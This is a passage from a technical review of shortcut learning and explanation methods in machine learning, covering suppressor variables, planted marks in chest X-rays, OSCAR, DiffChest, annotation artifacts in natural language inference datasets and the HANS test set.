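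Removing $x_2$ would make the model much less accurate. Suppose $y$ is equally likely to be 1 or −1, and $d$ follows a bell curve around zero with a standard deviation of 3. With both measurements, the model is always right. With $x_1$ alone it is right about 63% of the time, and with $x_2$ alone it does no better than chance. A developer who mistook $x_2$ for a shortcut because of its high attribution and deleted it would lose most of the model's advantage over guessing.

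Some common checks on explanations would miss this mistake. A *faithfulness* test removes or scrambles the features that a map ranks highly and measures how much worse the model does. Shuffling $x_2$ between examples would lower the accuracy to about 59%, so a method that highlights it would appear correct. Wilming and colleagues point out that such tests give methods higher scores for highlighting suppressors.

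Removing the whole watermark takes $d$ out of both measurements, so the inputs change from 4 and 3 to 1 and 0, and the output is still 1. If the watermark were a shortcut, removing it would change the output. Erasing only the part of the watermark on the background does change the output, so an experimenter who did only that could mistake a suppressor for a shortcut.

Suppressors can get even more weight than the features they help with. Wilming and colleagues also analysed a case in which both measurements are noisy and their noise is only partly shared. If $s_1$ and $s_2$ are the standard deviations of the noise and $c$ is its correlation, the best weights satisfy

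$$\frac{w_2}{w_1} = -\frac{c\, s_1}{s_2}.$$

With variances of 0.8 and 0.5 and a correlation of 0.8, the ratio is about −1.01, so the suppressor's weight is slightly larger in magnitude than the informative feature's. If $s_2$ is smaller, it can be many times larger.

Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024) give a medical example in *Explainable AI needs formalization*. Suppose a disease depends on blood pressure but not on age. Blood pressure normally varies with age, so a model may need the patient's age to judge whether a reading is high. Similarly, a hiring model might give weight to an applicant's sex to remove its effect from another measurement. A regulator could not tell from a high attribution to sex whether the model was discriminating or correcting for a bias.

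Nobody knows how common this is in practice. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) says the effect on explanations is hard to estimate and may differ considerably between fields. Suppression was not the main reason the maps highlighted the watermarks on the cat and dog photographs, since they highlighted the watermark more for networks that had no chance to learn to remove it.

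### The model or the data

Haufe and colleagues argue that an explanation method should have the *statistical association property*. If the method gives a feature $x_j$ a score that indicates importance, then the feature must be associated with the label $y$:

$$x_j \text{ is important} \;\Rightarrow\; x_j \not\perp y.$$

The symbol $\not\perp$ means "is not independent of". The gradient, LIME, SHAP, Integrated Gradients, LRP and counterfactual explanations all lack this property because they can give importance to suppressors. Replacing a deep network with a simple linear model does not solve the problem, since the linear model's weights can mislead in the same way.

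A method called Pattern has the property in the example above. It scores a feature by its covariance with the model's output rather than by its weight. The output in the example is $y$, so $x_1$ gets a positive score and $x_2$ gets zero. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen, 2025) extends the idea to more complex models. Its method, PatternLocal, starts from a local linear approximation such as LIME's and converts the weights in a similar way. On the XAI-TRIS pictures, PatternLocal gave less importance to irrelevant features than other methods did.

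But Pattern can make a different mistake. Suppose that hospital tags are associated with illness, and that a model ignores them and diagnoses patients correctly from their anatomy. The tags still have a covariance with the model's output, so Pattern would highlight them. An auditor needs to know both whether the model uses a feature and whether the feature is associated with the label:

| | Associated with the label | Not associated with the label |
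|---|---|---|
| Model uses it | Valid feature or shortcut | Suppressor |
| Model does not use it | Unused clue | Irrelevant feature |

Even the first cell contains both the signs of disease and the hospital tag. Haufe and colleagues call the property necessary but not sufficient.

Association with the label may not always be necessary either. Suppose that two marks each appear on half of the pictures, and that a patient is sick exactly when one mark is present without the other. Each mark is then equally common among sick and healthy patients, so neither is associated with the label on its own, but together they determine it completely. Under a strict reading of the property, a method could not highlight these marks, even though they form a perfect shortcut. One of the XAI-TRIS tasks works like this, and Clark and colleagues avoid the problem by also counting as important any feature they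 used to construct the label.

A defender of attribution methods could object to the requirement altogether. The output of $x_1 - x_2$ depends on $x_2$, so a method that aims to describe the model's function is right to credit $x_2$. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* likewise holds that an explanation should faithfully depict the function. The same defense applies when the watermark is new to the network. Watermarks lowered the scores of the networks trained without them, so some attribution to the watermark was justified.

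Haufe and colleagues reply that people cannot answer their questions from the function alone. The same weights can remove noise in one dataset and combine two independent clues in another, so an auditor checking whether a model relies on a shortcut also needs information about the data. Their argument is the stronger one for this purpose, although it does not make a description of the function wrong.

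They blame much of the confusion on the way researchers develop explanation methods. Researchers often invent an algorithm first and then look for uses, without defining what a correct answer would be. Haufe and colleagues propose the reverse order:

1. Find out what the users need to know.
2. Turn this into a formal problem.
3. Design a method that solves the problem.
4. Analyse mathematically whether the method meets the requirements.
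5. Test it on data for which the correct answer is known.
6. Improve other qualities, such as its stability.

Different users would need different methods. A regulator may ask whether sex unduly affects a hiring decision, a doctor may ask whether a diagnosis depends on something biologically irrelevant, and a developer may ask which inputs the model can do without. An ordinary attribution map best suits the developer's question, because deleting an input the model doesn't use does no harm, whatever its relation to the label. The answer to the doctor's question also depends on how the data arose, and Haufe and colleagues acknowledge that the full causal structure is rarely known in practice.

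## Chest X-rays with three planted shortcuts

Some explanation methods find planted shortcuts more reliably than the methods tested on the watermarked cats and dogs. Sun, Koch and Baumgartner (2023), in *Right for the Wrong Reason*, added three kinds of mark to chest X-rays and concluded that two of the six methods they tested could reliably reveal that a classifier relied on the marks. The attribution maps in the 2022 study of hand X-rays all came from gradients, so its negative result did not show whether other kinds of map would do better.

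### A tag, bright lines and a hidden edge

The X-rays came from CheXpert, a large public collection, and the classifiers had to detect an enlarged heart. The researchers modelled the marks on faults in real X-rays:

- a hospital tag in the lower left corner
- bright vertical lines, which foreign material in the path of the beam can cause
- a slanted block that hides part of the bottom of the image, as in many CheXpert images

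The researchers added one kind of mark at a time to 0%, 20%, 50%, 80% or 100% of the images with an enlarged heart, and never to the others. A rule that used only the mark would have an AUROC of 0.50, 0.60, 0.75, 0.90 or 1, respectively. The test images had marks in the same proportions, so learning the shortcut would make a classifier seem more accurate. The AUROC of both classifiers in the study rose with the share of marked images and almost reached 1.

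One classifier was a ResNet-50, a standard image network. The researchers explained its predictions with Guided Backprop, Grad-CAM, LIME, SHAP and Gifsplanation, which generates counterfactual X-rays. The other, Attri-Net, provides its own explanations. Its generator produces a map for each disease, and a logistic regression predicts the disease from that map alone.

### Two scores for each method

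*Confounder sensitivity* is the share of the mark's pixels that are among the 10% of pixels with the highest attribution. If $M$ is the set of pixels in the mark and $T$ is that top 10%, it is

$$\text{CS} = \frac{|T \cap M|}{|M|}.$$

Suppose a tag covers 200 of an image's 10,000 pixels, and 180 of them are among the 1,000 highest-scoring pixels. The sensitivity is 180/200, or 0.9. The location of the other 820 high-scoring pixels does not affect the result, because the researchers did not want to penalise a map for also highlighting the heart. A map of random noise would score about 0.1.

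The second score is the correlation between the maps of the same X-ray with and without the mark. If the mark changes the prediction, the map should change too, so the correlation should be low. Random noise would also score well, since two unrelated maps have a correlation near zero, so a good method needs high sensitivity as well as low correlation.

The researchers used only images whose predicted class changed when they added the mark, up to 100 for each test. This ensures that the classifier relied on the mark in those images, but it makes the scores hard to interpret for classifiers trained without marks. The researchers wanted a sensitivity of 0 for these classifiers, but the mark had changed the prediction for every image used, so some attribution to it would have been correct.

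### Why SHAP and Attri-Net did best

SHAP and Attri-Net came closest to the ideal combination of scores. SHAP detected tags extremely well but was poor at detecting the bright lines. Attri-Net had the most balanced results, and only its maps showed the lines in a way a person could interpret. The gradient-based methods did poorly. Guided Backprop had a similar sensitivity whether or not the training images contained marks, much as it did on hand X-rays.

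Sun and colleagues suggest that SHAP found the tags because it scores whole patches of the image. A small tag can fit inside one patch, while a long line crosses many. SHAP also measures how the output changes when patches are hidden or shown, which is close to removing the tag. Gradient SHAP, which failed to single out the shortcut in the cat and dog images, estimates its values from gradients instead. Neither reason fully explains SHAP's success, though, because LIME also hides patches and did less well.

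Attri-Net has the advantage that any shortcut must pass through the map to affect the prediction, but a person might still not recognise it there. The generator takes the whole X-ray as input, so it could in principle encode a tag as something that looks like anatomy, just as the two parts of a rationale model can learn a code. Attri-Net also can't explain a classifier that a hospital already owns.

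Both methods draw their maps without any information about the mark, so an inspector could discover a tag without suspecting one. Only the scoring requires the mark's exact location and a copy of the X-ray without it. However, the study did not test whether inspectors would notice the marks, and Sun and colleagues call experiments with people the ultimate assessment. The marks also appeared only on images of enlarged hearts, so the maps rarely had to show that a prediction depended on a mark's absence, which attribution methods do badly. The study is good evidence that SHAP can expose a small, visible tag on an image that has one.

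### Comparing networks over a whole dataset

Someone looking at a single explanation map can't easily tell whether it is unusual. *Protecting Publicly Available Data With Machine Learning Shortcuts* (2023) compares a clean network's explanations with those from a second clean network and from networks trained with shortcuts. The two clean networks' explanations differed, but generally by less than when one network had learned a shortcut. The hand X-ray study lacked this control.

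Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025), in *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations*, developed a fuller comparison called OSCAR. It tests whether a network relies on a known attribute of the people in the images, such as their sex. Suppose that a network has to recognise blond hair, and that nearly all the blond people in its training photographs are women. OSCAR would check it as follows:

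1. Train two more networks on photographs in which hair colour and gender are unrelated. One learns to predict hair colour (the balanced network) and the other to predict gender (the attribute network).
2. Draw attribution maps of every test image for all three networks.
3. Divide each map into the same blocks, average the attribution in each block, and rank the blocks from most to least important.
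4. Take each block's median rank over all the test images. This gives every network a single *rank profile*.
5. Measure how closely the audited network's profile matches the attribute network's after allowing for what both share with the balanced network.
6. Shuffle the blocks 10,000 times to see how often a match this close would arise by chance.

Step 5 uses a partial correlation. If $r_{TA}$, $r_{TB}$ and $r_{AB}$ are the ordinary correlations between the profiles of the audited network ($T$), the attribute network ($A$) and the balanced network ($B$), the partial correlation is

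$$\rho_{TA \cdot B} = \frac{r_{TA} - r_{TB}\,r_{AB}}{\sqrt{(1 - r_{TB}^2)(1 - r_{AB}^2)}}.$$

The invented ranks below show why the balanced network is needed. Networks 1 and 2 are hair colour classifiers that someone wants to audit.

| Block | Balanced network | Attribute network | Network 1 | Network 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hair | 1 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Eyes | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Chin | 3 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
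| Left background | 4 | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| Right background | 5 | 5 | 4 | 5 |

Network 1 has a correlation of 0.5 with the attribute network, mainly because both rank the background last. Its partial correlation is −0.11, which gives no sign of a shortcut. Network 2 ranks the chin first, as the attribute network does, and its partial correlation is 0.84. Using partial correlation should also remove some of the effect of salience, since an edge that stands out for all three networks will not make the audited network appear to use a shortcut.

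The shuffling test probably makes chance matches look rarer than they are. Neighbouring blocks tend to have similar scores, especially on Grad-CAM's coarse maps, and moving each block separately destroys this similarity. Achara and colleagues also resampled the test images to see how much the correlation varied.

### What OSCAR found

The researchers tested OSCAR on hair colour in face photographs, fluid around the lungs in CheXpert, and Alzheimer's disease in brain scans. They made gender or sex a shortcut in each task. For the first two tasks, only 50 of the 10,000 training images went against the shortcut.

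They also used the results to change the networks at test time, turning down the internal features in blocks that matched the attribute network and turning up those in blocks that matched the balanced network. The table shows the partial correlations and how this change affected the group with the lowest accuracy, such as blond men. As a control, they applied the same weights in the wrong places.

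| Task and network | Partial correlation | Worst group, unchanged | Worst group, reweighted | Worst group, wrong places |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hair colour, ResNet-50 | 0.96–0.97 | 20.8% | 74.8% | 21.1% |
| Hair colour, InceptionV3 | 0.85–0.86 | 17.2% | 38.0% | 27.1% |
| Lung fluid, ResNet-50 | 0.90–0.92 | 25.9% | 30.3% | 21.2% |
| Lung fluid, InceptionV3 | 0.76–0.80 | 34.6% | 33.4% | 26.1% |

For the brain scans, the partial correlation was 0.89. When the researchers weakened the shortcut by adding more training images that broke the pattern, the partial correlations fell, approaching zero for the X-rays and becoming negative for the faces.

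The reweighting is the best evidence that OSCAR found regions the networks used, because changing those regions changed the predictions. Reweighting worked much better for faces than for X-rays. Achara and colleagues think that traces of sex are spread across a chest X-ray, partly through the shadow of breast tissue, and that lung fluid has no fixed position either. Reweighting by location can't easily separate traces of sex from signs of fluid.

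To use OSCAR, someone must already suspect the attribute, record it for every image, and collect enough images to train the balanced network. The images must also be aligned so that a block covers roughly the same part of the body in each. A developer with all this could calculate each group's accuracy directly, and the low figures in the third column already show that something is wrong. OSCAR's main contribution is to show where in the image the problem may lie.

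### Several shortcuts in one dataset

Averaging over the whole dataset can hide a shortcut that affects only some images. In *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups*, Achara, Manickam and colleagues (2026) therefore calculate the partial correlation separately for each image and record how much each block contributes to it. They then group images with similar patterns, much as SpRAy does with ordinary maps. Their main experiments used eight groups, and an image could belong partly to several.

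One group of face photographs had a 90% error rate among its ten most typical images, which were mostly of blond men, compared with about 13% for the whole test set. The researchers had chosen to display the groups with the most errors, so they also ran a fairer test. They learned the groups from half of the test images and used them to predict which images in the other half the network would get wrong. The fifth of images rated most likely to be wrong contained well over a fifth of the errors, so an inspector could check those first.

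They also tried suppressing the shortcut regions and amplifying the other regions inside the networks. On chest X-rays, this reduced the accuracy gap between the best and worst groups by 12.8 percentage points for a vision transformer but by only 0.1 for a ResNet-50. Like OSCAR, the method requires a known attribute and the two extra networks. The researchers suggest repeating it for each attribute suspected of being a shortcut.

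The segment tables in *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* require a list of named parts instead of an attribute. A second model finds parts such as "eyes", "mane" and "watermark" in each picture, and the table gives each part's average attribution. Because the parts are sorted by name, the watermark can be in any corner; a changing position would be a problem for SpRAy. In the horse and zebra experiment, the watermark stood out once it was on about 15% of the zebra pictures.

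But the researchers had put "watermark" on the list themselves, in place of "neck". An inspector who had never thought of watermarks would have left it off. Broad names may be enough to reveal shortcuts in the background. In the tables for photographs of climbing, diving and fishing, for example, two networks usually gave more attribution to things like rock and water than to the person.

### Information that a network has but doesn't use

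Some auditing methods test whether a network's internal activations contain information about an attribute. Achara and colleagues tried this on their hair colour networks by training a simple classifier to predict gender from the activations. The classifier's AUROC was 0.98 for the ResNet-50 with the shortcut and 0.97 for the balanced one, although the balanced one was far more accurate on its worst group. The scores were so close that the test could not show which network relied on gender.

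In *ICON Decomposition*, Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026) criticise concept-based methods for a related reason. These methods usually test one concept at a time, so they also flag concepts that are merely correlated with the outcome or with one another. For example, if older patients are more likely to be ill and to have pacemakers, testing age and pacemakers separately may flag both even when the network uses only one.

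*An XAI-based Analysis of Shortcut Learning in Neural Networks* (2025) instead measures how much each neuron depends on a shortcut, using a *neuron spurious score*. The developer must supply a mask showing where the shortcut is, so the method can only examine a shortcut that someone has already found. The study applied the score to photographs of skin lesions with coloured patches. Removing the neurons most dependent on the patches helped only slightly, perhaps because the dependence was spread across many neurons. Achara and colleagues similarly found that removing the single direction that best revealed gender had almost no effect on their networks' predictions.

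### Generated X-rays that reveal tubes and wires

A counterfactual image can show whether a network responds to a lung, a rib or a tube, while an attribution map may only highlight the chest. In *Reconstruction of Patient-Specific Confounders in AI-based Radiologic Image Interpretation using Generative Pretraining*, Han, Žigutytė and colleagues (2023) built DiffChest, which both classifies and generates X-rays. They trained its image generator on 497,215 unlabelled X-rays and its classifier on another 18,489 that doctors had labelled.

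DiffChest summarises an X-ray as a list of 512 numbers, $z$, and predicts each finding from these numbers with a set of weights $w$. To see what the classifier associates with a collapsed lung, the researchers moved the numbers in the direction of the weights for that finding,

$$z^* = z + 0.3\,w,$$

and generated a new X-ray from $z^*$. It should look like the same patient with a collapsed lung. A radiologist then checked the generated X-rays for anything that was not part of the finding, such as tubes, cables or the wires that hold the breastbone together after heart surgery. Three radiologists looked for the same items in real X-rays labelled with that finding.

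| Finding | Extra items in the generated X-rays | Real X-rays with at least one of them |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial heart valve | Breastbone wires, ECG cables | 100% |
| Breathing tube | ECG cables, central venous catheter, breastbone wires | 94.4% |
| Fluid around the lungs | Breastbone wires, ECG cables | 42.2% |
| Lung metastasis | ECG cables, implanted port | 21.1% |
| Collapsed lung | Drainage tubes, breastbone wires | 16.7% |

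DiffChest's main advantage over OSCAR and the segment tables is that the radiologist could discover tubes and wires by looking at the generated images, without anyone having to specify them in advance. Han and colleagues conclude that DiffChest can identify confounders in training data.

That conclusion goes somewhat too far. The three radiologists looked only at X-rays that had the finding. ECG cables would help predict lung fluid only if they were less common on X-rays without it, and the percentages in the table do not show this. The images also don't prove that the classifier uses the cables. Features that often occur together may change together, as with the generated COVID-19 X-rays, so a test would have to add or remove the cables alone and check whether the prediction changed. DiffChest is better for suggesting shortcuts than for confirming them, and it explains only its own classifier.

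### Training a network to have better maps

If a map reveals a shortcut, developers might try to train the network until the map looks right. In *explanation-guided learning*, a person marks the part of each image that should matter, and training encourages the network to use that part. For example, Hesse and colleagues tested a penalty on attribution to coloured patches. But the network may learn to produce better-looking maps while still using the shortcut.

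Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, tested whether this happens. They pasted small pictures of clothing, shoes and bags onto photographs and trained networks to recognise the ten kinds of item. The shortcut was a coloured square in the corner, a type of background or a tint over the whole picture. It matched the item in 50%, 80% or 95% of the training pictures. In one test set the shortcut matched as often as in training, and in another they assigned it at random, so it matched only 10% of the time.

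They compared four kinds of guidance. Two change the pictures that the network sees, and two act on its attribution maps:

| Guidance | What it encourages during training |
|---|---|
| Sufficiency | Recognising the item with everything else removed |
| Uncertainty | Making no confident prediction when the item is missing |
| Invariance | Giving no attribution to anything outside the item |
| Alignment | Producing a map that matches the item's outline |

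Each kind adds a term to the usual training loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{classification}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{guidance}}.$$

The factor $\lambda$ sets the strength of the guidance. With invariance, for instance, the added term is the share of the attribution that falls outside the item. If 70% of a map's attribution falls on a shoe, the term is 0.3, and the model is trained to reduce it.

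The researchers measured the networks' behaviour separately from the maps. They tested the networks on pictures that contained only the item and on pictures that contained only the shortcut, then subtracted the shortcut-only accuracy from the item-only accuracy. A higher result means the network relies more on the item.

Sufficiency changed the networks' behaviour most. It raised accuracy on the test with random shortcuts by up to 4.8 percentage points on average, and the networks relied more on the items. Invariance and alignment had a larger effect on the maps. They increased the share of attribution on the item by up to 14 points on average, but raised accuracy by no more than 1.6 points. These accuracy gains may be overstated, because the researchers chose $\lambda$ using accuracy on the same test.

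Sufficiency worked best against the coloured square and strongly correlated backgrounds, because cutting the item out of the image leaves both behind. It helped less with the tint, which also colours the item. Guidance made little difference when the network had no strong shortcut to unlearn. A vision transformer gave broadly similar results, although it started from higher accuracy and had less room to improve.

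How much the maps improved also depended on the method used to draw them. Invariance and alignment had used the input gradient during training, and the clearest improvements were in maps from that method and its relatives, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients. Maps from LIME, SHAP and a third method that covers parts of the picture improved less, and less consistently. These methods test how the network responds when parts of the picture change, so their maps should also have improved clearly if the network had stopped using the shortcut.

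In one case, the researchers combined all four kinds of guidance to train a network on pictures in which the coloured square matched the item 95% of the time. Accuracy with random shortcuts rose, the network relied more on the item, and the maps highlighted it more. But a faithfulness test, which removed either the most or the least important pixels first, showed that the maps had become worse at identifying the pixels that affected the prediction.

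Dembinsky and colleagues' explanation is that the maps had shifted towards the item more than the network's behaviour had. The network still depended partly on the square, and someone who judged it by the new maps would underestimate that dependence. The pictures are artificial, and the researchers have not yet repeated the experiment with naturally occurring shortcuts, such as those in hospital X-rays.

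## Words that give away the label in text datasets

In text datasets, shortcuts often come from the habits of the people who wrote the examples. The best-known examples are in *natural language inference*, the task of deciding what one sentence implies about another. The label is "entailment" if the first sentence makes the second true, "contradiction" if it makes it false, and "neutral" if it leaves the question open.

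The Stanford Natural Language Inference dataset (SNLI) has more than 550,000 pairs of this kind. One of its first sentences is "A woman selling bamboo sticks talking to two men on a loading dock". Three second sentences go with it:

| Second sentence | Label | What the writer did |
|---|---|---|
| There are at least three people on a loading dock. | Entailment | Made the description vaguer |
| A woman is selling bamboo sticks to help provide for her family. | Neutral | Added a purpose |
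| A woman is not taking money for any of her sticks. | Contradiction | Added "not" |

Choosing the label should require both sentences. The three labels are about equally common, so a classifier that sees only the second sentence should be right about a third of the time. But crowd workers, paid to do short tasks online, wrote the second sentences. They saw a photograph's caption and had to write one sentence for each label. They could quickly contradict the caption by adding "not", or invent a purpose to get a sentence that may or may not be true.

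### What the second sentence gives away

In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) measured how much these habits reveal about the label. They trained fastText, a classifier that uses only the words and pairs of adjacent words in a text, on the second sentences alone. It labeled 67.0% of the SNLI test set correctly, compared with 34.3% for always choosing the most common label. On MultiNLI, a later dataset that also draws on fiction, letters and telephone speech, it labeled 52% to 54% correctly, compared with about 35%.

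Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, reached 69.0% on SNLI with a neural network. ("Hypothesis" is the usual name for the second sentence.) To find the words responsible, they calculated how often each word $w$ occurs with each label $l$:

$$p(l \mid w) = \frac{\text{count}(w, l)}{\text{count}(w)}.$$

If a word appears in 50 second sentences and 45 of them are contradictions, its score for contradiction is 0.9. An uninformative word would score about 0.33 for each label. These are some of the most telling words in SNLI:

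| Label | Words and scores |
|---|---|
| Entailment | instrument (0.90), least (0.90), humans (0.88) |
| Neutral | tall (0.93), trip (0.93), because (0.83) |
| Contradiction | nobody (1.00), asleep (0.91), sleeping (0.88), cat (0.84) |

Most of these words fit a simple writing strategy. A writer could produce an entailment by generalising "guitar" to "instrument", or a contradiction by saying that the person in the caption is asleep. Gururangan and colleagues think "cat" indicates contradiction because so many of the photographs show dogs. The instructions may also have encouraged some of these word choices. Their example caption was about two dogs running through a field, and the model answers mentioned "animals outdoors" for entailment and running "to catch a stick" for neutral. "Animal" and "outdoors" are among the five words that most strongly indicate entailment.

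Length is another clue. Neutral second sentences had a median of nine words, while 60% of the entailed ones had seven or fewer, perhaps because workers often wrote them by deleting words from the caption.

Cleaning the dataset by deleting a few words would be hard. Even the most predictive words are fairly rare, so the classifier must combine many clues. Filtering out examples can also create new shortcuts. Gururangan and colleagues point out that if every contradiction containing "no" were removed, the word would then indicate that the label is *not* contradiction.

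### Ten datasets and two kinds of clue

Poliak and colleagues ran the same test on ten datasets. The table shows six of them.

| Dataset | Source of the second sentences | Second sentence only | Most common label |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | Crowd workers | 69.0% | 34.3% |
| MultiNLI | Crowd workers | 55.5% | 35.5% |
| SPR | Templates | 86.6% | 65.4% |
| SciTail | Science questions and answers | 66.6% | 60.0% |
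| FN+ | First sentence with one word replaced | 61.1% | 57.5% |
| MPE | Simplified photo captions | 42.4% | 42.4% |

On six of the ten datasets, the classifier was more accurate than always guessing the most common label. On the other four, including MPE, it gave every pair the same label. The largest relative gains were on the two datasets for which people had written sentences to fit a label. On SNLI, the classifier was twice as accurate as always guessing the most common label.

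A high score doesn't always indicate an artifact. On SPR, the classifier did better than the best published model that read both sentences, which scored 80.6%. But many of the second sentences state that something was aware or sentient, and a person can guess that "Experts were sentient" is true and "The campaign was sentient" is false without reading the first sentence. These guesses rely on knowledge about the world, although they still make the dataset a poor test of inference.

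The clue in FN+ is grammaticality, an accidental result of how the data was made. Software replaced a word in the first sentence, and unsuitable replacements often produced nonsense such as "That is the way the system creations". Poliak and colleagues checked 100 sentences that the classifier had labelled correctly, 50 as entailed and 50 as not entailed. They found that 88% of the entailed sentences were grammatical, compared with only 20% of those not entailed.

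These results show that the clues exist, but a model that reads both sentences might not use them. Gururangan and colleagues tested this by dividing the SNLI test set into "easy" pairs, which fastText got right from the second sentence alone, and "hard" pairs, which it got wrong. Three of the strongest models of the time scored 92% to 93% on the easy pairs and 69% to 73% on the hard ones. The researchers conclude that the models relied heavily on the clues. Some of the drop could instead come from ambiguous or mislabelled pairs, which may be more common in the hard set. The models must also have used the first sentence, because fastText's clues led to the wrong answer on every hard pair.

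### HANS, a test for shortcuts that use both sentences

A classifier that sees only one sentence of a pair can't reveal shortcuts that depend on how the two sentences match. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons: Diagnosing Syntactic Heuristics in Natural Language Inference*, suspected that models answer "entailment" whenever all the words of the second sentence occur in the first. In the MultiNLI training set, 2,158 pairs support this rule and 261 contradict it, so a model that followed the rule would be right on about 89% of the pairs it applies to.

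The HANS test set contains 1,000 pairs from each of 30 sentence templates. It covers the general rule and two narrower versions of it. Each rule gives the right answer for half of its pairs. The table shows how BERT, then one of the best language models, did on HANS after training on MultiNLI.

| The rule assumes entailment if the second sentence | Pair for which the rule is wrong | BERT, rule right | BERT, rule wrong |
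|---|---|---|---|
| Reuses words from the first | The doctor was paid by the actor. / The doctor paid the actor. | 95% | 16% |
| Is an unbroken string of words from the first | The doctor near the actor danced. / The actor danced. | 99% | 4% |
| Is a complete grammatical unit of the first | If the artist slept, the actor ran. / The artist slept. | 98% | 16% |

BERT scored 84% on the ordinary MultiNLI test but did far worse than chance (50%) on the HANS pairs that break the rules. Three older models mostly did worse still. HANS pairs are somewhat tricky for people too. Crowd workers got 76% of a sample right, compared with 97% for three linguists. But the crowd workers did about equally well whether the correct answer was entailment (75%) or not (77%), so their mistakes probably didn't come from following these rules.

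McCoy and colleagues blame the training data more than the network, because BERT can distinguish subjects from objects in other tasks. When they added 30,000 pairs like those in HANS to the training set, making it about 8% larger, BERT scored 100% on every part of HANS and did as well as before on MultiNLI.

Some of that improvement came from new shortcuts. In one experiment, all the added pairs with passive sentences had the answer "not entailment". BERT then got 0% of the passive pairs with the answer "entailment" right, probably because it had learned that a passive first sentence means no entailment. On a separate collection of sentences comparing two things, the added training raised BERT's accuracy on short pairs that break the word-overlap rule from 28% to 73%, but on long ones only from 26% to 33%.

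These scores come from models from 2018 and 2019. People usually give a current language model the task in a prompt, without training it on SNLI or MultiNLI, so it is less likely to rely on patterns in those crowd workers' writing. The artifacts still matter to anyone who trains a classifier on the data. *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) again uses a classifier that is given only the second sentence, this time built on ELECTRA, a successor to BERT.

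Newer models also learn shortcuts when their training data contain them. In *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*, Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026) built classifiers on two Gemma 2 language models, with about 2 billion and 9 billion parameters, to identify people's professions from their biographies. In the training data, gender predicted profession. The classifiers got about 70% right on a balanced test, compared with about 95% for classifiers trained on balanced data. The larger model did barely better than the smaller one. Both are far smaller than the strongest models of 2026, and their results don't show how those models handle HANS.

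### Finding planted words

An attribution method that scores single words can't easily display a rule about word order or overlap. A telltale word such as "nobody" should be easier. When Bastings and colleagues planted invented words in film reviews and Wikipedia comments, they used three rules of increasing difficulty:

- **Single word:** "#0" means that the label is 0, and "#1" means that it is 1.
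- **Word in context:** "#0" and "#1" have these meanings only if a third invented word is also in the text.
- **Ordered pair:** the text contains both "#0" and "#1", and whichever comes first gives the label.

The two harder rules imitate a real shortcut that classifiers learn from film reviews, which is to rely on phrases like "3 out of 10". No single word in such a phrase is enough to predict the label, and the order matters. For these rules, the researchers also added single planted words to some of the original texts without changing the labels, so a network couldn't rely on one word alone.

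They ranked the words of each text by their attribution and used two measures. *Precision* is the share of the planted words that are in first place, for the single-word rule, or in the first two places, for the other rules. *Mean rank* is how far down the ranking one has to go, on average, to find all of them. If the two planted words are in first and ninth place, precision is 50% and the rank is 9. Two methods with similar precision can have very different mean ranks. In one test with comments, two ways of using the gradient had precisions of 56% and 60% but mean ranks of 13 and 21, so someone reading down the list would, on average, have found both words much sooner with the first.

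The table shows the precision for long film reviews.

| Network and method | Single word | Word in context | Ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network, gradient | 100% | 50% | 52% |
| Recurrent network, gradient × input | 100% | 35% | 81% |
| Recurrent network, Integrated Gradients | 100% | 71% | 79% |
| Recurrent network, LIME | 100% | 66% | 80% |
| BERT, gradient | 99% | 87% | 96% |
| BERT, gradient × input | 59% | 35% | 50% |
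| BERT, Integrated Gradients | 99% | 62% | 61% |
| BERT, LIME | 99% | 77% | 71% |

Almost every method found the word when the rule used only one, but the methods differed widely when it used two. Testing only the one-word rule would have hidden how much the choice of method matters. The plain gradient was clearly the best choice for BERT but among the worst for the recurrent network.

Results also varied by task. In the recurrent network, the gradient found every planted word in long reviews but only 37% of those in Wikipedia comments. Bastings and colleagues note that one abusive phrase is enough to make a comment toxic, whereas a review's label reflects its overall tone. They did not test whether this explains the difference.

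How the software scores a gradient can matter as much as the choice of explanation method. The gradient for one word is a list of hundreds of numbers, which the software has to turn into a single score. It can use the list's geometric length or its average. For the list (3, −4), the length is 5 and the average is −0.5, because positive and negative values partly cancel. BERT's high gradient scores in the table come from the length, while the average never gave more than 46% on any task. Pezeshkpour and colleagues had used the average in earlier work, and Bastings and colleagues think this is why those attributions found so few planted words. But the length is never negative, so it doesn't show whether a word counts for or against the label.

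Integrated Gradients depends on its baseline in a similar way. With BERT and short reviews, it found 29% of the single words when the baseline was all zeros and 71% when the baseline was the placeholder that BERT's original training uses for hidden words.

Bastings and colleagues speculate that gradients work well for BERT because it has connections that skip layers, which may make the gradient less noisy. Each result comes from a single trained network, so small differences between methods could be due to chance. Large differences still pose a practical problem. In one ordinary film review, the gradient ranked the name "Eastwood" highest, Integrated Gradients put it in the middle, and two other methods put it last. A developer who wanted to know whether the classifier relied on actors' names could not have told which ranking to believe.

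### Removing features inside the network

Some methods look for a shortcut in the network's internal activations instead of in the words of the text. Individual neurons are hard to interpret because each one responds to many unrelated things. A *sparse autoencoder* is a second, smaller network that rewrites the activations $x$ as a sum of patterns that are easier to interpret, called features:

$$x = \sum_i f_i(x)\, v_i + b + \varepsilon(x).$$

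Each $v_i$ is a fixed pattern, and $f_i(x)$ is how strongly that pattern is present. The autoencoder learns to keep most of these strengths at zero, so only a few features are active at a time. The constant $b$ is the same for every text, and $\varepsilon(x)$ is whatever the features don't capture.

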